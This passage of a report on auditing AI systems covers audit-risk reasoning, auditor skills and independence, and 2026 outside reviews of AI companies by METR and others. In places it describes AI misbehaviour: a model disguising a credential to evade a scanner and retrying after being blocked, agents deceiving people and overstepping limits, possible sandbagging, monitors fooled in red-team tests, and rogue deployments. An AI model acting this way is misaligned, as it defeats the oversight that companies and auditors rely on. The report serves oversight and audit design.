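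Five other factors affect how much to test the model and how much to rely on controls. The first is the severity of the possible harm, which determines how much audit risk is acceptable. A 5% chance of wrong approval may be tolerable for a hiring tool but not for a model that could help kill thousands of people. The second is the rarity of the failure, which limits how much direct tests can establish, as the one-in-a-million example shows.

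How long audit evidence stays valid depends on how quickly the system changes. Under ISA 330, a financial auditor can rely on an earlier test of a control that hasn't changed, but must retest it at least every third audit, or every year if it guards against a significant risk. AI auditors will seldom be able to wait that long. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues report that major models come out roughly every 110 days, while even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks. An auditor who spends most of the time between releases testing a model may finish shortly before its replacement arrives. It may then be better to test a control that will apply to both models, provided the auditor checks it again with the new one.

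An auditor's access determines which controls they can rely on. A researcher who can only query a public chatbot can't test its internal monitoring and should treat control risk as 100%. But the researcher's queries pass through the public filters, so the results are evidence about the model and filters together.

Incentives to deceive make some evidence less valuable. Financial auditors respond to a risk of fraud by seeking evidence from third parties, visiting unannounced and varying their tests from year to year. An AI auditor may have to allow for deception by the model as well as by the company. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how far the auditor can rule out deception by the company, and consider the top two of their four grades not yet feasible.

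### Three claims compared

The following comparison applies these considerations to three claims: that a hiring tool selects men and women at equal rates, that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and that a company detects people who misuse its model for cyberattacks.

| | Equal selection rates | Inability to help make a weapon | Detection of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim rests on | The tool's dispositions | The model's inability | An outside safeguard |
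| Severity | Lost jobs and unlawful discrimination | Possibly many deaths | Depends on the attack |
| Rarity | Selections are common and easy to count | A single success refutes the claim | Attacks are rare in ordinary use, but the auditor can plant them |
| Pace of change | Each update or new group of applicants | Each new model or better way to draw out its abilities | Attackers change their methods when blocked |
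| Access needed | Complete records of applicants | The model without filters, preferably with retraining | The live monitor and its alerts |
| Incentive to deceive | The employer may supply flattering records | The developer wants to release, and the model may do badly on purpose | Staff may prepare for an announced test |

To check whether selection rates are equal, the auditor should rely mostly on direct tests, since complete applicant records show the rates however good or bad the controls are. The auditor still needs to check the controls that ensure the employer's list includes everyone who applied, because missing rejections would distort the rates. The auditor also needs to examine how changes to the tool are approved before saying anything about next year.

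For the weapon claim, the auditor should again start with direct tests. Experts should spend weeks trying to get real help from the model on the hardest steps of the work. Millions of ordinary conversations would be a poor use of time, because few ordinary users ask about weapons. If the experts fail even after retraining the model, that is fairly good evidence that it can't provide this help, though a better team might succeed.

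If the experts do succeed, the developer has to make a different claim, probably about its safeguards, and the auditor has to test those. Chat filters wouldn't be enough, because they don't protect against theft of the weights, so the auditor would also have to examine who can copy the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't make this claim.

For misuse detection, control tests should come first, since the claim is about a control. The auditor could open several accounts, attempt varied simulated attacks without warning the staff who read the alerts, and record how many the staff catch and how quickly. If the staff caught all of 59 attempts, that would support a miss rate of at most 5% for attacks like these, as with the 59 clean reviews. Someone at the company has to agree to the test beforehand, or the company might treat the auditor as a real attacker.

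A control that passes an audit can stop working when attackers change their methods. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in August 2025 reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the attackers left most of the work to AI. A monitor that looked for a person giving step-by-step orders might have passed an audit in August and missed the later campaign. The auditor also needs some direct tests of the model to learn how often it helps with misuse.

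### Cost, disruption and how long findings last

Auditors also have limited budgets, and companies will only put up with so much interruption. Gomez and colleagues considered both limits when they compared audits of models, of the safeguards around them (which they call the "system" level) and of governance.

| Level | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
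| Model | High: jailbreaks and models change quickly | High: needs scarce specialists and repeated tests | High: may hold up a release |
| System | Medium: logging and access controls change more slowly | Medium: ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills | Medium: affects important infrastructure but usually not the release itself |
| Governance | Low: decision rights seldom change | Low: mostly interviews and documents | Low: adds reporting but doesn't restrict the technology |
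| All three together | Low: one level can compensate for another | High: needs several kinds of expert | Medium: the company can spread the work out |

These ratings are judgments, and Gomez and colleagues mention facts that complicate some of them. Many leading developers already have outsiders test their models before release, so one more test may cost less than the "high" rating suggests. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and Gomez and colleagues accept that such growth can change a company's risks long before the next annual audit. The "low" rating for a combined audit is also only partly convincing, because its model tests go out of date as quickly as they would alone.

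The comparison is more useful for scheduling audits than for choosing between them. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits suitable for governance and stable controls. They would audit models and fast-changing controls every three or six months, but only where the risk is high or something has gone wrong, because engineers and safety staff have to spend time answering the auditors' questions. They also suggest automated checks between audits. But an auditor checking the claim that a model can't design a weapon shouldn't choose a governance audit because it is cheap.

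### Where the analogy breaks down

The formula can mislead even in accounting if the auditor estimates each risk separately. Suppose half of a model's faults are obvious and half are subtle. The company's controls miss 10% of the obvious faults and 90% of the subtle ones, and so do the auditor's tests. Each misses 50% of all faults, so multiplying the two figures gives 25% as the share that gets past both. The real share is 41%, because 1% of the obvious faults and 81% of the subtle ones get past both.

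The multiplication would have been right if the auditor had used the correct detection risk, which is the chance of missing the faults that got past the controls. These faults are mostly subtle, and the auditor misses 82% of them, which gives 50% × 82% = 41%. The PCAOB's sampling appendix defines the auditor's risks this way, although it also calls them "independent". Testing a detection method on a typical mixture of faults will make it look better than it is.

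AI auditors are especially likely to make this mistake, since the company's monitor and the auditor's grader may be similar AI models that miss the same problems. In the study of security flaws described earlier, three OpenAI models all accepted the same false claim, so the third judge gave no extra protection in that case.

A model can also affect the controls that are supposed to restrain it. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, disguised an access credential to get past a scanner. The closest equivalent in accounting is a dishonest manager rather than an ordinary error, which nobody is trying to hide. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors who identify a risk of fraud must perform direct tests designed for that risk, even if they also test the controls. The same approach makes sense for a model that might evade a monitor. Because the model can affect the controls, a control risk measured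 with one model may be far too low for a more capable one.

Also, nobody knows most of the numbers in the formula. In the hiring example, an auditor who put the inherent risk at 8% instead of 80% would need only 47 clean applications without relying on controls, down from 276. At 4%, the formula would require no direct tests, because the inherent risk would already be below the acceptable audit risk. For a new and severe danger, two reasonable experts could easily differ by more than these estimates do.

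AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* raises the same objection in accounting, where every input is subjective and the auditor is therefore applying mathematics to opinions. It still considers the equation useful for planning an audit. The PCAOB similarly presents its version as a planning aid, not a formula that includes every relevant factor. ISCA's *Summary of Conforming Amendments SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, which covers Singapore's versions of the international standards, allows auditors to express risks in percentages or in words, and treats appropriate assessments as more important than the method.

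This reply is good but limited. Without knowing any probabilities, an auditor can still refuse to give credit for an untested control, demand stronger direct evidence for a riskier claim, and recognize that adding irrelevant tests doesn't help.

But putting the considerations in order doesn't justify precise reductions in testing. An auditor using the formula to set a sample size should calculate it with the highest and lowest plausible values for each risk. If the answer ranges from 276 tests to none, the estimates aren't good enough to justify fewer than 276.

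## What auditors need to know

Auditors need practical experience to estimate the figures in the audit risk formula. Experience with CV-reading software helps them estimate how often it gets dates wrong, and experience attacking AI systems helps them judge whether planted attacks resemble real ones, but few people have both. According to Verma and colleagues, people expect AI auditors to know about AI, statistics, data science, software engineering, business processes, corporate governance, law and the effects of technology on society. Hardly anyone knows all of this, but each kind of examination requires only part of it.

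### Skills for each kind of examination

| Examination | What the auditor needs to know | What an auditor without it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box test | Statistics, the field of use, and how to draw out a model's behaviour | Pool two jobs and miss that the tool selects fewer women for each |
| White-box examination | Machine-learning research | Report a signal inside the model without checking whether a random one does as well |
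| Process audit | How developers build models, and the law | Accept a test score without asking whether the training data contained the answers |
| Control test | IT, security and audit methods | Sample from a list that omits the failures |

Black-box tests can require specialist knowledge, even though anyone can type a question into a chatbot. If the question is about a weapon, only a specialist can tell whether the answer would work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors in such areas to have deep expertise in the subject as well as in AI. Piazzi (2024), in *A Proposed High-Level Approach to AI Audit*, likewise advises choosing a team with skills in the field where the model operates. For a hiring tool, that means including someone who knows how recruiters use a ranking and why applicants have career gaps.

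Drawing out a model's behaviour is a separate skill. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A less skilled team might have found nothing, and its failure would have looked like evidence that the safeguards worked. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, asks auditors to disclose their qualifications so that readers can judge whether they were capable of a thorough evaluation.

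White-box work requires research training because the results are easy to misread. In the study of security flaws described earlier, removing a probe's signal changed some of the model's verdicts, but removing random signals did too, which makes the first result less impressive. A researcher would know to make that comparison, and would also know that when retraining fails to bring out an ability, the model may lack it or the training settings may have been wrong.

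A process auditor needs legal knowledge partly because some illegal practices look responsible. For example, an engineer might see adjusting applicants' scores by sex as a sensible fix, although US law prohibits it. For testing controls, audit training matters more than exceptional ability. A machine-learning researcher without that training could find a subtle flaw in a monitor but fail to check whether anyone reads its alerts.

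### Can someone audit controls without understanding the model?

People often suggest that ordinary IT auditors can examine the safeguards around a model and leave the model itself to specialists. Gomez and colleagues support a version of this. They think IT and security audit skills transfer well to the safeguards because auditors can use established methods, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and rely less on scarce AI specialists.

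This works well for checking who can access a model's weights. Suppose a company says that only 40 named engineers and six programs can read them. An IT auditor gets the list of permissions directly from the storage system, compares it with the list of current staff and checks who approved each account. The auditor then tries to open the files from an account that shouldn't have access, and searches the logs for large transfers. These checks are much the same as those for a bank's customer records, so the auditor can do them without knowing what weights are.

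The auditor may need help to find every copy of the model. Besides the released one, there may be versions saved during training, compressed copies and copies retrained for customers. An hour with an engineer would probably be enough to learn what to look for.

Whether a monitor's error rate is acceptable is a much harder question. Suppose a monitor reads records of what an AI agent did, and the company says that it misses 5% of harmful actions. The same IT auditor can run 200 known examples through it and count ten misses. But suppose that in 160 of the examples the agent's reasoning states what it is about to do, and in the other 40 it doesn't. The monitor misses 2 of the 160 (1.25%) and 8 of the 40 (20%). If the company's next model states its intentions in only a fifth of cases, the miss rate becomes

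0.2 × 1.25% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.25%,

although nobody has changed the monitor. An auditor would have to know something about how models are changing to see this coming.

The auditor also has to know what the agent does after the monitor blocks it. If the agent keeps trying and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. OpenAI's long-running model tried again in a different way after a scanner blocked it. A 5% miss rate might be tolerable if the company stops an agent at the first alert, but might be far too high if the company lets the agent continue.

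A stricter setting also raises more false alarms. Suppose it cuts misses from 5% to 2% but raises false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of harmless actions. With 100,000 harmless actions a day, reviewers would get 1,000 false alarms instead of 100 and might start dismissing them unread. Whoever chooses between the settings needs to know how much damage the missed actions could do.

An auditor can establish that a control exists, runs and covers the right accounts without understanding the model. Judging whether the control is good enough does require that understanding if the control's success depends on how the model behaves. Gomez and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by placing the reliability of classifiers that block harmful outputs under model audits, which they agree need scarce specialists. In this report, such a classifier counts as a control.

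### Should the audit team mirror the development team?

Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who wants auditors to sample models' ordinary use, also wants them to have much more expertise than an IT audit team would. He told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team. If a role has no counterpart, he says, "then that role can't be audited".

His rule makes most sense when the auditor has to judge whether a decision was good. An auditor who knew nothing about health care would probably have accepted cost as a measure of patients' needs, as the developer of the American hospital algorithm did. It is too strict when the auditor only has to find out what happened. Auditors didn't need expertise in face recognition or crime prediction to find that six of nine Dutch organisations didn't know which staff had access to their algorithms. Gomez and colleagues'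 view therefore suits the test of access to the weights, and Chiodo's suits the test of the monitor.

Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents. He says auditors given a million documents can get no more done than auditors given none. An outsider might take weeks to find the document that records a decision, but an engineer can point to it. However, people's accounts are weak evidence that a control worked, so the auditor still needs records to check them against. Interviews also work better when the interviewer knows the job, since an auditor who has never trained a model may not notice an evasive answer about training.

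*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) combines these demands. The auditors it describes would be as qualified as subject experts, and would first learn the company's architecture, methods and standards. Outside auditors would have to work with the developer for an extended period, with access to source code and training materials.

### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced teams

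A company that wants its own audit function can employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. In the combined arrangement, called co-sourcing, the company's chief audit executive plans the work and brings in outside specialists for parts of it. Gomez and colleagues compare the three arrangements.

| Team | Knowledge | Independence | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Knows the company and its systems well, but may have to learn how to run audits | Can report to the board, but outsiders may not trust it | Lowest risk, because sensitive material stays inside |
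| Co-sourced | Combines inside knowledge with outside specialists | More credible, because outsiders take part in important reviews | Medium risk; the company can reserve the most sensitive material for its own auditors |
| Outsourced | Knows auditing and other companies, but may know less about AI and this company | Looks the most independent, unless the firm also sells the company consulting or software | Highest risk, because the company must share sensitive data or narrow the audit |

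They favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can call on specialists as needs change. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from outsourced to co-sourced and then to largely in-house auditing between 2018 and 2024.

Co-sourcing looks like the best compromise in this comparison, but its advantages partly conflict. Showing the outside specialists only what the company's own auditors pass on keeps the material safer but makes the specialists less independent. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, in which METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions rather than on inspecting the sensitive evidence itself.

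Using outside auditors carries a security risk. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May other attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Brundage and colleagues think an internal audit function is too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. They want an independent lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract the parts that need other expertise. For example, a large accounting firm could work with a specialist AI tester. One danger is that the lead auditor merely puts a respected name on a subcontractor's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial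 auditing.

### Auditors who become colleagues

Auditors who spend months in a company learn how it works, but they may also become less willing to criticise it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in the leading AI companies. Chiodo objected that auditors who get a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff "really become part of the company". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

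These are predictions, but other kinds of auditors already take the danger seriously. Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards from finance and information security:

- waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction
- a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company, and disclosure of any shares that other team members own
- strict separation of auditing from consulting
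- payment that doesn't depend on the result
- limits on how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client.

Some of these rules would be hard to apply. Other industries often limit the income from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only leading AI companies would need at least seven clients to stay within 15%, and at least ten to stay within 10%. There may not be enough such companies, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, and former employees may be unable to sell theirs quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks on an audit, but not lead it.

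Most of these rules concern money and careers, so they do little about friendship. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes periodically rotating the people who audit each team and the company as a whole, but every newcomer then has to learn the company's systems from scratch. An audit firm could instead keep its embedded staff in place and have colleagues who have never worked at the company write the conclusion. But those colleagues would depend largely on documents, which Chiodo thinks are of little use without access to people.

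### Credentials and accreditation

Illinois has passed the first US law that requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors, starting in 2028. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

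NetChoice, an industry group, argued that the auditing profession could not feasibly meet the requirement. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. That is a fair description of the present, but the necessary skills exist across separate organisations, which have until 2028 to combine them.

Auditors can already get some formal training. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must hold its general IT audit certificate or an accepted accounting or internal audit qualification. ISACA widened the list of accepted qualifications in 2025 (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*). The certificate lets auditors add AI to their existing skills, but a machine-learning researcher would first have to qualify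 as an auditor or accountant.

Candidates for the certificate take an exam, and holders renew it every three years through continuing education, without another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*. At the pace Gomez and colleagues report, about ten major models would come out in that time. In an ISACA survey, 85% of "digital trust" professionals, a group that includes auditors, said they would need more AI skills within two years to keep their jobs or advance.

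Few other competence standards exist. ISO/IEC 42006 covers only those who certify management systems. Davis and colleagues point out that third-party auditors in aerospace must complete training in a specific quality standard. Over half of the 58 documents in their review of AI system audits didn't specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Most of the documents were proposals or concepts, though, so these figures describe the research literature better than they describe working auditors.

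Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then qualify in specialities such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or testing what models can do. People without accreditation could do limited technical work, which would help train them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds that training should differ by role, change as attacks and laws change, and perhaps include simulated failures. Models with planted faults, like those in AuditBench, could serve as a practical exam.

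Somebody would also have to check the auditors' work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit, modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. One way to inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now choose the outsiders who assess them.

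### The shortage of qualified people

The evidence on the supply of auditors is mostly indirect. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had only 35 staff in the summer of 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but couldn't find the people. 金融界 summarises the interview in Chinese in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

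Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there aren't enough skilled people to do the audits proposed in a Massachusetts bill. The bill would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months, or roughly four examinations a year for each company. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs told Transformer that a bill she is working on would have the government do some of the work while private auditors build capacity.

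Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, since they already have many of the technical skills and could use the income. They also warn that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could cost them far more than the audit pays. They therefore suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as someone remains liable if the system causes harm.

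## How access shaped the findings of outside reviews in 2026

Even a skilled evaluator can report only on what a company lets it see. METR reviewed leading AI companies several times in 2026, on widely varying terms. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. To judge any of these reviews, a reader needs to know what the reviewers examined, what they could see, what they concluded, and whether the company could block or edit what they published.

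### One assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed the companies instead of particular models so that it could repeat the exercise at intervals without waiting for a release. This also let it cover models that had not yet been released to the public.

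Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning traces, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI. METR then considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence for each, which came partly from METR's own work and partly from the companies.

| Question | METR's own tests | Evidence from the companies | What METR found |
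|---|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure | How staff used agents | Agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
| Motive: would they try to do harm? | Cases of cheating on METR's tasks | Private reports of incidents, and the companies' own adversarial tests | Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
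| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | Benchmarks on which models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and experiments on how misleading that reasoning can be | Details of the models' architecture, training and monitoring | Monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled |

METR also used public sources, such as the documents that companies publish with new models. It gave little weight to benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

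An outsider with access to the models could repeat most of the tests of means, but the finding on opportunity depends more on the companies' word. For example, METR thought that monitors which read a model's reasoning were likely to work, partly because the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. That statement is hard to check by querying a model. If a company was mistaken about its own training, METR's confidence in the monitors would be too high, because models that researchers penalised for bad reasoning have kept cheating while their written reasoning looked harmless.

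In one test that required inside access, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool some monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had. METR concluded that the leading models would find it very hard to get past the monitors, because those models had to do their hard thinking in writing, where a monitor could read it. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a model that could plan an attack without writing anything down. METR reported in October that it had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which it ran with Redwood Research, another research group.

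METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make it robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months, so these limits may no longer hold. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

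### What the four companies could remove

METR did not need the companies' approval for the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. METR had less independence in some earlier engagements, when it had to submit reports for approval.

The companies still had two other ways to affect what readers learned. They could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. They could also leave the exercise unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. A company with bad results has the strongest reason to leave, so a report on the companies that stay may make the industry look safer than it is. New York's published bias audits have a similar problem, because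 employers largely decide whether the law covers them.

METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgment calls. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it softened them. But customers can't learn from the report which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring, though METR may have a good idea.

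### A review of Anthropic's argument

METR later published two reviews of different sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company released in August. The section on misalignment is an argument made up of numbered claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or that appears only in some contexts.

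Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

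METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but accepted only part of the argument for it, and the part it accepted will weaken as models become more capable.

The internal version contained a few examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers had no way to find evidence that was missing from both versions. Anthropic had overlooked one of its cybersecurity incidents until staff assembled transcripts for METR in August, so even an honest internal report can be incomplete.

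Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and changed none of their conclusions.

### A review with internal data

The other review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its results on November 5 in two documents. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses what the company wrote in August, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own estimate.

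METR had much more access this time. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12 and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's staff saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, but didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

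METR learned some things simply by reading the private version of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

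METR was then able to make its own estimate from the internal data. It compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Method | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing Anthropic's models | Between 1.1 and 2.9 times |
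| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny, the lower figure in the last row could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

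METR therefore still had a wide range of possible answers after eleven weeks. The access was more useful for checking what had caused the acceleration. With figures on computing power, METR could be confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considers this guess very uncertain.

In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public wording alone gave readers little reason to suspect this.

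### Published conclusions and withheld evidence

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

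Anthropic had more power over the October review, which it could have vetoed, but it removed nothing, probably because a short review of one document contained few secrets. A review based on eleven weeks inside a company contains many more, so deeper access can improve a conclusion while making it harder for outsiders to check.

The two reviews don't show how much access affected METR's findings, because they covered different questions. One was whether models might secretly work against their developer, and the other was how fast a company was improving its models. An insider can look up numbers that help answer the second question, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the first. METR also spent far more time on the second. A fair test would give similar teams the same question and different access. The closest comparison is METR's earlier review of the automated research section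 in Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it had then: five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the models had changed by August, so even that comparison would mix the effects of access and time.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to rely on reviewers' verdicts, because companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra adds that other researchers can't help develop those methods if the reasoning stays private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues for keeping some relevant information secret because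 it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company says that outside evaluators can see this information and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

METR's November assessment supports arguments both for and against publishing redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it all together, so more readers would have been especially useful. But publishing information that helps every developer move faster could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. Showing the redacted evidence to a second independent evaluator would solve part of the problem without publishing it.

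### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company for a time with access to staff and internal systems. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It sees three problems with this.

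- Some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public can. A misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or sabotage the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend as much on procedures and controls as on the model, such as whether the monitors cover every use of it.
- Models may recognise that someone is testing them.

Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Apollo, the behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. In June, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had reached a related view, that evaluators would need deep access to a company's systems.

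The argument is convincing about what late tests miss. It doesn't show that embedded evaluators would catch those problems, because OpenAI's own staff already had employee access and the attack still happened. Apollo Research also hopes to do embedded evaluations itself. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo accepts that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings in its decisions. It wants developers to state specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or refute.

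In September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which gives a standard for judging such arrangements. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. They say evaluators should also have full editorial control, a direct line to the board, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues even if their findings are unwelcome. Companies should be able to redact only temporarily, and only to protect a few critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also want several organisations at each company and evaluators to say where they disagree.

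### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On November 16, the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the description of each assessor's planned work.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
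|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results, monitoring records and some of the researchers |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests pick up deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | A handful of models with full reasoning traces, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
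| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | The models' internal activity, which it analyses with its own software |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

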